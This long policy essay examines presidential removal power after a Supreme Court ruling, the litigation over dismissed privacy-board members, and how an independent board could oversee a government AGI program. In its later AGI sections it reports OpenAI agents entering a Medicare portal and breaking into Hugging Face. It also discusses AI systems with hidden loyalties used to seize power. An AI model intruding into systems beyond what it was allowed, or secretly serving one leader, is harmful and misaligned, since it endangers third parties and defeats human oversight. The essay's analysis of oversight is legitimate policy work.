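In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court seemed to limit the president's power to dismiss officials. William Humphrey was a Republican on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The law allowed the president to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." President Roosevelt wanted someone friendlier to the New Deal and dismissed Humphrey in a one-line letter that gave no such cause. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for his pay. The Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It held that the FTC exercised "no part of the executive power" because it mainly helped Congress by writing reports and helped the courts by judging complaints and suggesting remedies. That description understated the FTC's executive role, since the agency also brought charges against companies,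 but the ruling gave Congress a model for dozens of later agencies.

*Wiener v. United States* (1958) matters most to the PCLOB members because the statute in that case did not mention removal. President Eisenhower had dismissed a member of the War Claims Commission, which decided claims by Americans whom the enemy had imprisoned or interned during the Second World War. The Court inferred that Congress had meant to protect the commissioners, since people who judge claims need to be free of outside pressure.

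The Court moved further in this direction in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), when it upheld protection from removal for an independent counsel who investigated crimes by high officials, although prosecution is plainly executive work. But in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it held that Congress could not protect the bureau's single director. It described removal at will as the general rule, with one exception for certain lower-ranking officials and another for expert agencies led by several members. In a part of his opinion that two colleagues joined, Chief Justice Roberts suggested that Congress could solve the problem by putting a multimember commission in charge of the bureau.

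### The argument in *Slaughter*

That suggestion lasted six years. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. He had nominated Slaughter in 2018. She sued and won in the trial court, which considered itself bound by *Humphrey's Executor*. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 6–3. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority, and Justice Sotomayor wrote the dissent, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson.

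Roberts began with the decision in 1787 to have a single president. Most state governors at the time could act only with the consent of a council, and some delegates to the Constitutional Convention wanted something similar for the national government, but they lost. Alexander Hamilton defended the decision in *The Federalist*, arguing that when several people share power, each can blame the others and the public cannot tell whom to punish.

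Sotomayor agreed that there is only one president but denied that this gives him an unlimited power to dismiss officials. Hamilton, who favored a single president, wrote that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint" officials. Parliament had also restricted the English king's power to remove even senior officers, so the majority's president would have more power over removals than the monarch the colonists had overthrown. Roberts replied that by "displace" Hamilton may have meant "replace," a reading scholars still dispute. The English history is harder for him to answer, because Aditya Bamzai and Saikrishna Prakash, whose work he cites for his own side, accept that Parliament could override the Crown's usual power to dismiss at pleasure.

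Roberts next argued that the Constitution expects the president to have officers to assist him, because no one can carry out every federal law alone. The Constitution orders the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed." If an officer can use the president's power against his wishes and keep the job, Roberts reasoned, the president no longer controls that power. The founding generation also generally assumed that whoever appoints an official may remove him.

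But Sotomayor pointed out that the president doesn't appoint senior officers alone, because Congress must first create the office and the Senate must consent. If the power to remove follows the power to appoint, it ought to be shared too. She read the clause about faithful execution as a duty, which a president can still perform if he can dismiss officials for neglect or misconduct. Roberts thinks control requires the power to replace an official who competently follows a policy the president dislikes, and Sotomayor doesn't.

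Both sides spent many pages on a debate in the summer of 1789, when the First Congress was creating the Department of Foreign Affairs. The draft bill made the department's head "removable by the President." James Madison and his allies had this wording deleted because it might suggest that Congress was giving the president a power he already had under the Constitution. The final text instead assumed this power in a clause about who would keep the department's records if the president dismissed the secretary. According to Roberts, Congress thereby recognized removal as part of the executive power, and it can't limit removal any more than it can limit the president's power to pardon.

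Sotomayor answered that the House had been debating whether the Senate must agree to a dismissal. No version of the bill addressed whether Congress could require a reason for a dismissal, and Prakash had concluded in an earlier article that the First Congress did not decide that question. Sotomayor also pointed to the Sinking Fund Commission, which the same Congress created to manage the national debt. Its five members included the vice president and the chief justice, whom no president could dismiss from their main jobs. Roberts thought the president could still have removed them from the commission. There is no record of a president trying, so it is hard to know whether he was right.

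The dissent's evidence gets stronger after 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railroads and let the president remove its members only for cause. Presidents of both parties signed similar laws for more than a century. Roberts was unpersuaded and compared these laws to the legislative veto, which let one house of Congress cancel an executive action. The Court struck it down in 1983, although Congress had written nearly 300 such provisions into law over 50 years. Sotomayor thought the comparison unfair because the legislative veto broke the Constitution's explicit rules for making law, and the Constitution has no explicit rule about removal.

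Writing for the majority, Roberts argued that *Humphrey's Executor* had always rested on a nearly fictional account of the FTC and that the Court had since classed rule-writing and law enforcement as executive work. He wrote that all that remained of the decision was its observation that an agency with "no part of the executive power" may fall outside the general rule, and he overruled anything else that was left. Sotomayor replied that Congress had built much of the modern government in reliance on the decision. Within weeks of the 1935 ruling, for example, the House rewrote the bill for the National Labor Relations Board to include the protection from removal that the Court had just approved. She also argued that if Congress has given the FTC too much power since then, the Court could have taken away the extra powers and left the commissioners' protection alone.

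### Does removal keep officials answerable to voters?

Roberts's broadest argument was about democratic accountability. Voters cannot dismiss an FTC commissioner, and if the president can't either, no elected official is clearly responsible for the commission's decisions. When officials use power badly, he wrote, people should know "whom to blame" and whom to vote out. He also doubted that independent agencies are free of politics, arguing that they tend to become more dependent on Congress instead. He took this point from a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who is now a justice and joined the dissent.

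Sotomayor thought the Constitution made room for continuity and impartial administration as well as accountability. Presidents already influenced the FTC by choosing its chair and shaping its budget, and its priorities had changed from one administration to the next. Officials also have a reason to flatter anyone who can dismiss them at any moment. Senator Daniel Webster warned of "pliant subserviancy" in 1835, when Andrew Jackson was replacing hundreds of officials.

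Roberts's argument is much more convincing for a regulator than for a watchdog. The FTC writes rules for whole industries and has won penalties of hundreds of millions of dollars, so it is reasonable to want an elected person to answer for what it does. But in the same essay of *The Federalist* that Roberts relies on, Hamilton says that the people need two safeguards against those who hold power: public opinion and the "opportunity of discovering" misconduct. A board that reports on secret surveillance helps people discover misconduct. If its members fear dismissal, they may report less, and voters will know less about what to blame the president for. Protecting the members from dismissal could therefore make the president more answerable. The majority had no reason to consider this, because the FTC's job is to regulate companies.

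### What the Court left open

After establishing the rule, Roberts called the FTC's own case "not a close case." The commission writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings and sues in federal court. He then added a short passage on the decision's limits. Justice Thomas joined the rest of the opinion but not this passage, and gave no reason, though five justices still supported it.

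In it, the Supreme Court declined to define the outer bounds of executive power and left the status of several kinds of official undecided. Some are judges of courts outside the regular judiciary, such as the Tax Court, who lack the life tenure that Article III gives ordinary federal judges. Others perform functions traditionally handled outside the executive branch, and the Court's example was the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Neither category helps the PCLOB, which decides no cases and has no such tradition.

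The remaining category, offices without executive power, could help the PCLOB. Roberts wrote that not every office Congress creates comes with executive power, and cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a case about the Federal Election Commission. In *Buckley* the Court distinguished the power to sue lawbreakers, which is executive, from powers "of an investigative and informative nature," which Congress may treat as aiding its lawmaking. The PCLOB's powers are close to the second kind. However, Roberts's examples of bodies without executive power were the Boy Scouts of America, a society of florists and Georgetown University. These are private organizations with charters from Congress, and none has a legal right to read classified files.

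Sotomayor did not seem confident that the passage would protect investigative bodies. She listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the agencies she expected the decision to affect, alongside powerful regulators such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

*Trump v. Cook* (2026) concerns the Federal Reserve more directly. President Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, whom the law protects from removal without cause. In the passages Justice Sotomayor quotes in her *Slaughter* dissent, the Court traces the Federal Reserve's history back to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress created in 1791 and 1816, and stresses that both were independent. It also describes both independence and the appearance of independence as central to the Federal Reserve's design. In a concurrence, Justice Kavanaugh warned that even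 temporary uncertainty about that independence could cause economic upheaval.

*Cook* should not be read as protecting independent boards in general. The passages Sotomayor quotes explain what is special about a central bank, and in *Slaughter* the majority ties any exemption for the Federal Reserve to its "distinct historical tradition." Members of the PCLOB, which Congress first created in 2004, could argue that a surveillance watchdog also needs to look independent to be useful, especially to European governments, but the board lacks the kind of history that supports the conclusion in *Cook*.

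### *LeBlanc v. PCLOB*

Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten sued on February 24, 2025, four weeks after the White House cut them off from the board. Trump had nominated both of them in his first term. Sharon Bradford Franklin, the third dismissed Democrat, whose service was about to end anyway, did not join the suit.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Walton of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for them. He accepted that the statute does not expressly limit removal, but concluded that the board's structure and function clearly showed Congress had intended a limit. He also held that the limit was constitutional and that he could order the two men reinstated. Bloomberg Law's *US Privacy Board Democratic Members’ Dismissal Overturned* reported that the loss of the quorum was one factor he weighed in favor of reinstatement. He thought the public had a substantial interest in independent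 advice while Congress was debating whether to renew controversial surveillance powers.

The administration responded, as quoted by Nextgov/FCW, that the president may remove personnel "who exercise his executive authority." That is a fair summary of the rule the Supreme Court adopted a year later, but the administration assumed that members who can only give advice exercise some of that authority, which is the point in dispute.

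The government appealed, and on July 1, 2025, three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit suspended Walton's order. They thought the government would probably win because the statute contains no language restricting removal. They also relied on *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), in which the Supreme Court had suspended orders that returned dismissed members of two other agencies to work. The justices had reasoned that letting a dismissed official keep exercising executive power harms the government more than staying out of office harms the official.

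LeBlanc and Felten asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider, but the eleven judges' order of July 18 in *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025) did not return them to their seats. The court had scheduled argument on the appeal for October 28, but on October 1 it took the case off the calendar to wait for *Slaughter*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

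The appeal reached a panel in November 2026. Just before the argument, James (2026) urged the court to side with the members and pointed out that the case could affect other agencies. The article, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, was written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a liberal legal institute. The panel does not seem to have ruled by early December.

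### Did Congress limit the president's power?

The members' best evidence is the 2007 rewrite of the law, in which Congress gave them six-year terms and deleted the clause saying that they served "at the pleasure of the President." If they still served at the president's pleasure after 2007, it is hard to see what deleting those words achieved. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that their lawyer told the judges at the November argument that deleting the clause and moving the board out of the Executive Office of the President showed that Congress meant to keep it independent of the president. The timing supports this argument, since Congress acted within three months of press reports that White House officials had rewritten the board's first report.

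The government argues that Congress knows how to write a clause limiting removal and didn't write one here. The Justice Department's brief, quoted in MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025), called it "particularly implausible" that Congress had created such a limit in a major rewrite of the statute. Without a clause, the ordinary rule is removal at will, and even Slaughter's lawyer accepted a default of that kind. On the government's reading, Congress deleted a sentence that merely repeated the default.

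The debate of 1789 gives the government a good precedent. Madison's allies also deleted a clause saying that the president could remove an official, and they did it to confirm his power. Deleting such a clause therefore doesn't prove that Congress wanted to take the power away. But Madison's side explained its reasons and added wording to the bill that assumed the president could dismiss the secretary. The 2007 law has no wording that either assumes or denies such a power.

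The six-year terms give the members only limited protection from dismissal. In 1897 the Supreme Court let the president dismiss a federal prosecutor before his term ended, based on its reading of the statutes governing the office. Sotomayor, however, cited research suggesting that in the founding era officials with fixed terms could not be dismissed before those terms ended, and in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803) Chief Justice Marshall treated an official with a five-year term as not removable at will.

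Recent cases require more explicit wording. Four days before the appeals court suspended Walton's order, the Supreme Court repeated in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) that a limit on removal requires "very clear and explicit language." The phrase comes from *Shurtleff v. United States* (1903), in which the Court let the president dismiss a customs appraiser without stating a reason, even though the statute listed grounds for dismissal. The closest precedent is probably *Severino v. Biden* (2023), from the same appeals court. It concerned the Administrative Conference of the United States, which studies how agencies work and recommends improvements. Although the conference has little power, the court held that the president could dismiss its council members because Congress had not clearly said otherwise.

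The remaining precedent is *Wiener*, in which the Court did infer protection from removal when the statute was silent. The appeals court confined it to bodies that judge cases and therefore need complete freedom from executive interference. The members can reply that a board that examines the executive branch needs that freedom at least as much as one that decides compensation claims. This seems right as policy, but it is a weak argument from precedent because the Supreme Court itself has limited *Wiener* in the same way.

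The strongest point in the members' favor may be a footnote by Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*. He observed that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had been independent in practice despite having no formal clause limiting removal. Congress might have relied on the same understanding in 2007. But Gorsuch was describing a custom that he thought the Court was ending, so a judge could easily use the footnote against the members.

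Members of Congress (2025) and the law professor Peter Swire, in *Brief of Peter Swire as Amicus Curiae Supporting Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2025), also tried to explain what Congress meant in briefs supporting the dismissed members. But legislators' opinions in 2025 are weak evidence of what an earlier Congress intended, and the government probably wins on this point. The November panel did not have to follow the July 2025 order, which was only a preliminary judgment, but it did have to take *Severino* and *Braidwood* seriously.

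### Does an advisory board hold executive power?

If the court finds that Congress did limit removal, it will have to decide whether Congress had the power to do so. Walton thought it did, but he was writing when *Humphrey's Executor* was still good law and the question was whether a board held "substantial" executive power. After *Slaughter*, the members probably have to show that their board holds no executive power.

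They can compare the board with the FTC, power by power. The PCLOB cannot write rules, decide cases or sue anyone. It must ask the Attorney General to issue subpoenas, and the Attorney General can refuse. It reads files and publishes opinions, and Congress can do both through its own committees. The president can reject everything the board recommends, so its members never use his power against his wishes. *Buckley* fits this description, and Roberts cited it on this point. Gorsuch wrote separately that Congress can of course enlist experts to advise it.

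The government can reply that the board belongs to the executive branch, where Congress deliberately left it in 2007. The president appoints its members, and the appeals court classed them as principal officers because they report to nobody else. *Slaughter* allows Congress to create independent agencies to help with its own functions, but not to "foist those agencies upon the President." The board advises the president and his departments as well as Congress. It may also coordinate the work of agency privacy officers, which goes beyond advice. Roberts wrote that the Court had abandoned the idea of powers that are only partly executive, so one small executive task might bring the whole board under his rule.

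There is also a practical argument for letting the president dismiss members. An adviser with access to secrets is useful to a president only if he trusts that person, and Roberts ended his opinion by insisting that the president must have officers he can trust. This argument is persuasive for the board's advice to the president but less so for its reports to Congress, which Congress wanted so that it would not have to rely on people the president had chosen for their loyalty.

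The outcome depends on whether officials count as executive because of the work they do or because of their place in the government. If the test is work, the members have the better argument, because commenting on a surveillance program is different from running one. If the test is place, they lose, because the statute puts them in the executive branch. Roberts usually wrote about officers who "exercise the President's power," which favors a test based on work. But he also described his rule as covering everyone under the president's "general administrative control," without mentioning their work in that sentence. A lower court could fairly quote either phrase to support its ruling.

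The other watchdogs would find this harder. The DNFSB issues its own subpoenas and can require the Secretary of Energy to report to it, and a court could well treat both as executive powers. Inspectors general can also issue subpoenas. A for-cause rule for presidentially appointed IGs would probably have to rest on the old exception for lower-ranking officials, since each IG works under an agency head. *Slaughter* did not overrule *Morrison*, which applied that exception to the independent counsel. But in *Myers*, the Court held that the president could dismiss a postmaster even though he was a lower-ranking official.

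### What a victory would bring

Even a complete victory in *LeBlanc* would not give the board a quorum. In May 2025, Judge Walton recognized Felten's right to serve only until January 2026 at the latest (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). Only LeBlanc could still return, and he and Williams would be one member short.

LeBlanc might not return at all. The government argued in *Slaughter* that courts cannot put a dismissed official back in office, even if the dismissal was illegal. The majority did not have to decide this, because it found the dismissal lawful. Sotomayor rejected the argument, partly because courts have long had other ways to settle who holds a public office, such as mandamus, an order that makes an official perform a legal duty. She cited *Cook* for that history.

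The appeals court can avoid most of these questions. If the judges decide that Congress never limited removal, the members lose, and the court has no reason to rule on whether Congress could have limited it or whether advisory boards hold executive power. That seems the most likely result. Congress could then add a removal clause to the statute, but the president might well veto it, and his lawyers would argue that it was unconstitutional.

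## What would overseeing an AGI program demand of a board?

As of December 2026, the US government has no publicly known program to build AGI. It has the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to speed up science with AI, and the Super Intelligence Force, a small group of officials who coordinate AI policy. Neither has an independent oversight board. If the government started an AGI program, its oversight board would share the weaknesses of the PCLOB and the DNFSB, including members whom the president can probably dismiss at will. It would also have to work faster than those boards do, see secrets that officials guard more closely, hire scarcer experts and report on a program that matters more to the president.

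### What the government is building now

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department is to combine federal supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI models on one platform, where AI agents can test hypotheses and run parts of experiments in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who directs the mission, wants to double the productivity of the country's $1 trillion in yearly research spending within a decade, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026). The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects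 in the first year.

Genesis could still move toward AGI. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025) notes that the mission's tasks seem to match a 2025 law that gave the department $150 million for AI work, including "self-improving" models for uses such as chip design. The paper also stresses that an executive order can't create funding or legal powers, so the mission's growth depends on Congress.

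Congress has so far been cautious about funding Genesis. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reported in November that about 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion and companies another $2.5 billion in computing power, access to AI models and other help. But both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and the Senate's draft bill would allow about $468 million for related work. In Zhang's (2026) *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting other research money to Genesis.

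Congress's control over the budget is probably currently the strongest outside check on Genesis. The order creates no board. It requires the Secretary of Energy to send the president a yearly report through the White House science adviser and budget director. The report must cover the platform's status, users, research results and partnerships, but it doesn't have to cover accidents or AI systems that misbehave, or be sent to Congress. The department's inspector general can audit Genesis like any other program. The DNFSB has no general role, because its job is nuclear safety.

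Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The force answers to the president and his chief of staff. Trump had talked of an AI force modeled on the Space Force, a branch of the military. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) reports that the new force will not work as a research laboratory. It has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, it will also review how the government receives reports of breaches and hacks.

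A secret AGI program could exist, but an office's new name is not evidence of one. An order of September 29 told agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence." When the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office in November, its existing programs continued unchanged, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

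### The White House Accord

On the same day as the renaming order, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure they do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways."
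- An internal team will check that these controls work and fix any problems.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will assess the controls too.
- An independent committee of the company's board of directors will receive reports from all of these people and make sure problems are fixed.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories agreed only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. None of the four layers involves a government official, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor or common method of testing. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Trump would name someone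 to oversee the accord. Clayton was appointed five days later.

Implementation had barely begun by early December. On December 3, members of the administration's task force met the signatories and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027. They "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same January date. Outsiders can now tell whether a company has missed a deadline, but nobody can penalize the company for missing it.

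The accord would help little with a government AGI program. It covers companies, and a federal agency has no board of directors to form an independent committee. If the government hired a signatory to build the system, the company's auditor could check the company's controls but would have no authority over what officials did with the finished model.

### What people have proposed

The best-known call for a national AGI program came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, with long-term contracts for AI and data center companies and top priority for the supplies they need. The recommendation did not include an oversight body.

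The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create a safety-testing program for advanced AI inside the Energy Department. Developers would have to take part before deploying a system, or pay at least $1 million a day. That power would be much stronger than any the PCLOB or the DNFSB has. But the Secretary of Energy, who runs Genesis, would also run the testing. If his department ever built an AGI system, he would be judging his own work. Congress created the DNFSB because of the same arrangement in nuclear weapons.

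Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a new regulator, the Department of Artificial Intelligence, in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Their bill would make companies suspend advanced work until the department set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Sanders plans to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The penalties TechRadar describes fall on companies and their executives, so it isn't clear what would happen if a federal agency broke the ban.

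In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that industry and the administration might soon agree on a regulator like FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers and is funded by them. Industry took part in the accord that followed, but the accord did not include a regulator. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent evaluation and stronger risk management, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

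The most detailed list of powers comes from an expert panel that advised California's governor in November. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the panel's proposals would let state officials order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous system if its developer refused to act. The state would license auditors and could revoke the license of any that lost its independence. Developers would have to show that they can shut their models down and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. A state almost certainly could not impose these duties on a federal program, but Congress could give the same powers to a federal board.

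All these proposals mainly address accidents or misuse by private companies. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers the danger that someone could use AI to seize power. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, and soldiers or officials can refuse, but advanced AI could do their work instead. The paper warns about AI systems that are loyal to one leader, systems with loyalties hidden from their users, and powerful capabilities that only a few people can use. It recommends testing models for hidden loyalties and spreading access and control among several institutions. In a government program, the board would therefore have to watch the president too.

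### Speed

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government received a report of this on September 10, 84 days later. No American watchdog failed here, because the company was private and the government was foreign. But a board overseeing an AGI program would have to learn about this kind of event much sooner, because an agent that has entered one system may enter others in the meantime.

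Some delay is unavoidable because the builder may not know what its system has done. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in an attack that ended on July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible on July 20, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A rule requiring quick reports only helps if the builder is also looking for incidents.

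Developers in California have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the governor's panel wants to cut this to 48 hours. A report written after two days will often be incomplete or wrong, and a board could waste time on false alarms. Even so, the shorter deadline seems better when an agent may still be active.

The existing boards work on a much slower schedule. The PCLOB's staff spent about 16 months on their latest section 702 report, and after a DNFSB recommendation the Secretary of Energy has more than four months to produce a plan. That delay is tolerable for a plutonium building, where the equipment will be much the same four months later. An AI laboratory may have replaced the model by then, so the plan would fix a system it no longer uses.

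### Classified access

The PCLOB's members can learn a lot by reading files, and the DNFSB's engineers can walk around a building. A board could not learn enough about an AI model by either method, because the model's designers do not write its behavior down anywhere. The board's staff would have to run the model, give it difficult tasks and read the logs of what its agents did.

The most valuable secret in an AGI program would be the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Someone who stole them could run the model without paying to train it. Every extra person with access adds some risk of theft, so the program would have a better reason to refuse a board a copy of the weights than the Energy Department had for withholding documents from the DNFSB. The board's staff could work on the program's own computers instead, but then the officials they were checking would control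 the equipment and could watch every test.

Companies' trade secrets add another barrier. If the program used private models, as Genesis does, the agency might tell the board that a record belonged to the company, while the company might say that only the agency could release it. The Genesis order requires the Energy Department to write policies on trade secrets and agreements on sharing data and models, but it includes nothing about access for outside reviewers. A subpoena power as weak as the PCLOB's would not be enough for a board to overcome this barrier.

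The rules for an AGI program may be secret. In August 2026 the White House met leading AI companies to discuss how the government would handle their most advanced models, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials were not publishing the result. If the government keeps its rules for commercial products private, it is unlikely to publish the rules for a secret program. A board could then find a violation and be unable to tell the public which rule the program had broken.

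### Technical staff

The DNFSB has struggled to keep a quorum, but it can find nuclear engineers, and they work from safety standards the Energy Department has developed over decades. An AGI board would have neither advantage. The accord's signatories have only agreed to meet and establish standards, so the board's staff would often have to decide for themselves what counts as safe. They would need to understand models at least as well as the people who build them, and most people with that knowledge work for the companies or hope to.

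Outside auditors have a similar problem. Rif Saurous works for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and depends on the laboratories for access. He told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories to keep working with them. The governor's panel suggested that state officials could assign auditors to companies, so that a company could not choose a friendly one. A federal board could do the same, but the officials who assigned its auditors would have to be independent of the program.

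Auditors may also be hard to hire. Under the accord, six of the world's largest AI developers and suppliers are each supposed to find one by the end of December, and California is setting up a registry of auditors. A board with a government budget would be competing with these companies for the same small group of people. It might get some of them on loan from a company, but someone who expects to go back there in a year has a reason not to offend it.

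### The president's stake

A president usually inherits the programs that the existing boards examine. Section 702 dates from 2008 and the nuclear weapons complex from the 1940s. An AGI program would probably be the president's own project, and its success could decide how voters and other governments judged him.

Clayton's job is both to keep the United States ahead in AI and to assess its dangers. He told the Wall Street Journal that being first "will better enable us to address those risks" (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). He may be right, since a country that falls behind has little influence over how the leading country behaves. But an official who believes this will see any delay as a danger. A board that recommended a three-month pause in a training run would be asking the president to accept what his own advisers consider the greater risk.

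The risk that someone will use AI to seize power worsens this conflict. A board that tested a government model for hidden loyalty to the president would be investigating the person who could dismiss its members. Inspector General Michael Atkinson alerted Congress to the Ukraine complaint, and President Trump fired him seven months later.

The president has one good reason to want such a board. The system might be secretly loyal to someone else, such as a contractor, a general or a foreign government, and officials inside the program might not notice or might not tell him. Tests that could expose a president's misuse of the system would also protect him from misuse by others. A president who trusts his staff may not be persuaded, and he would have to accept the board before he knew whose misuse it would find.

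Congress has more reason to press for oversight when its majority and the president belong to different parties. Democrats won majorities in the November 2026 elections, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that they will investigate the AI companies. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, proposes a special committee of both chambers to deal with the dangers of automated AI research. The president could not fire the committee's members, but he could reject its findings as partisan more easily than he could those of a board with members from both parties.

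### The case against a new board

Some people think a new body would do harm. In *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (Townhall, 2026), Joel Thayer calls the accord "the right first step" and prefers it to years of rulemaking by agencies that move far more slowly than the technology. He worries that strict rules would stall American development while China's continued. He also wants the companies to promise to use at least 75 percent of their computing power to serve customers and researchers instead of improving their own models. He thinks the evaluators already inside the companies could check this, with "no new agency and no need for a rulemaking."

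Thayer is right about speed. A board that needed a year to get its members confirmed and another to write its first report would be of little use. But the accord's published wording only commits each company to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, which it has until the end of December to hire. It does not put evaluators inside the companies. His argument is also about private companies, which compete with each other, face lawsuits and answer to state laws. A secret government program would be under few of these pressures.

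The administration argues that tighter regulation could help Chinese companies and that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI. The Justice Department set up a task force for this in November. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it targets foreign states, criminal organizations and others who use AI unlawfully, and will also advise on legislation that avoids "burdensome regulation." Prosecutors can punish a hacker who misuses a model, but they are much less suited to checking whether a lawful government program is safe, and they work for an Attorney General whom the president can dismiss.

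Another objection is that the government should not start such a program at all. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be hard to hide and could provoke China into sabotaging it. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. If they are right, designing a board risks making a bad idea look responsible. But the president can start a program without waiting for Congress to design a board, as he did with Genesis.

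## Where in government could an AGI oversight board sit?

Congress could put a board overseeing an AGI program in the executive branch, with the power either to stop the program or only to investigate it and report. It could also give the job to a body of its own, assign part of it to judges, or pay an auditor outside government. Each choice affects who can dismiss the overseers and how much they can accomplish before they are dismissed.

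### An executive board that can stop the program

Congress could create a five-member board and forbid the AGI program to start a large training run or deploy a finished model without the board's approval. The president would appoint the members with the Senate's consent, and the board's inspectors would work inside the program. The most similar existing body is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can refuse to license a commercial reactor.

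After *Slaughter*, the president could almost certainly dismiss these members at will. Their lawyers might argue that the board does not exercise executive power, because Chief Justice Roberts wrote that an agency does so when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties," and this board would act only against the government. But *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), which Roberts cites for his definition of executive work, concerned an official who did not regulate private parties either. His calculations determined how much the president had to cut from the federal budget. A board that decides under a statute whether a federal program may go ahead is probably executing the statute in the same sense.

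Congress could write a protection clause anyway, but that might be worse than having none. When the justices find such a clause invalid, they usually strike it and leave the agency's powers in place, a practice Roberts defended in a footnote to the Supreme Court opinion. The president would then control a veto that Congress had designed for independent experts. Justice Gorsuch warns about this in his concurrence, writing that existing agencies' powers "have just been reassigned to the President." If the AGI board could also stop work at private laboratories, a president could use that power against companies that had displeased him.

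A president trying to defeat the board would dismiss the members who voted no and nominate people likely to vote yes. If the program could proceed unless the board objected, he could leave the seats empty instead. If it needed the board's approval, empty seats would stop it, so he would have a reason to fill them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could still set quorums and supermajority rules. On a board with three members from the president's party and two from the other, a rule requiring four votes would require at least one vote from the minority party. Such rules may leave the board slow to act or unable to act, which a president who believes he is racing China would find hard to accept.

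### An executive board that investigates and reports

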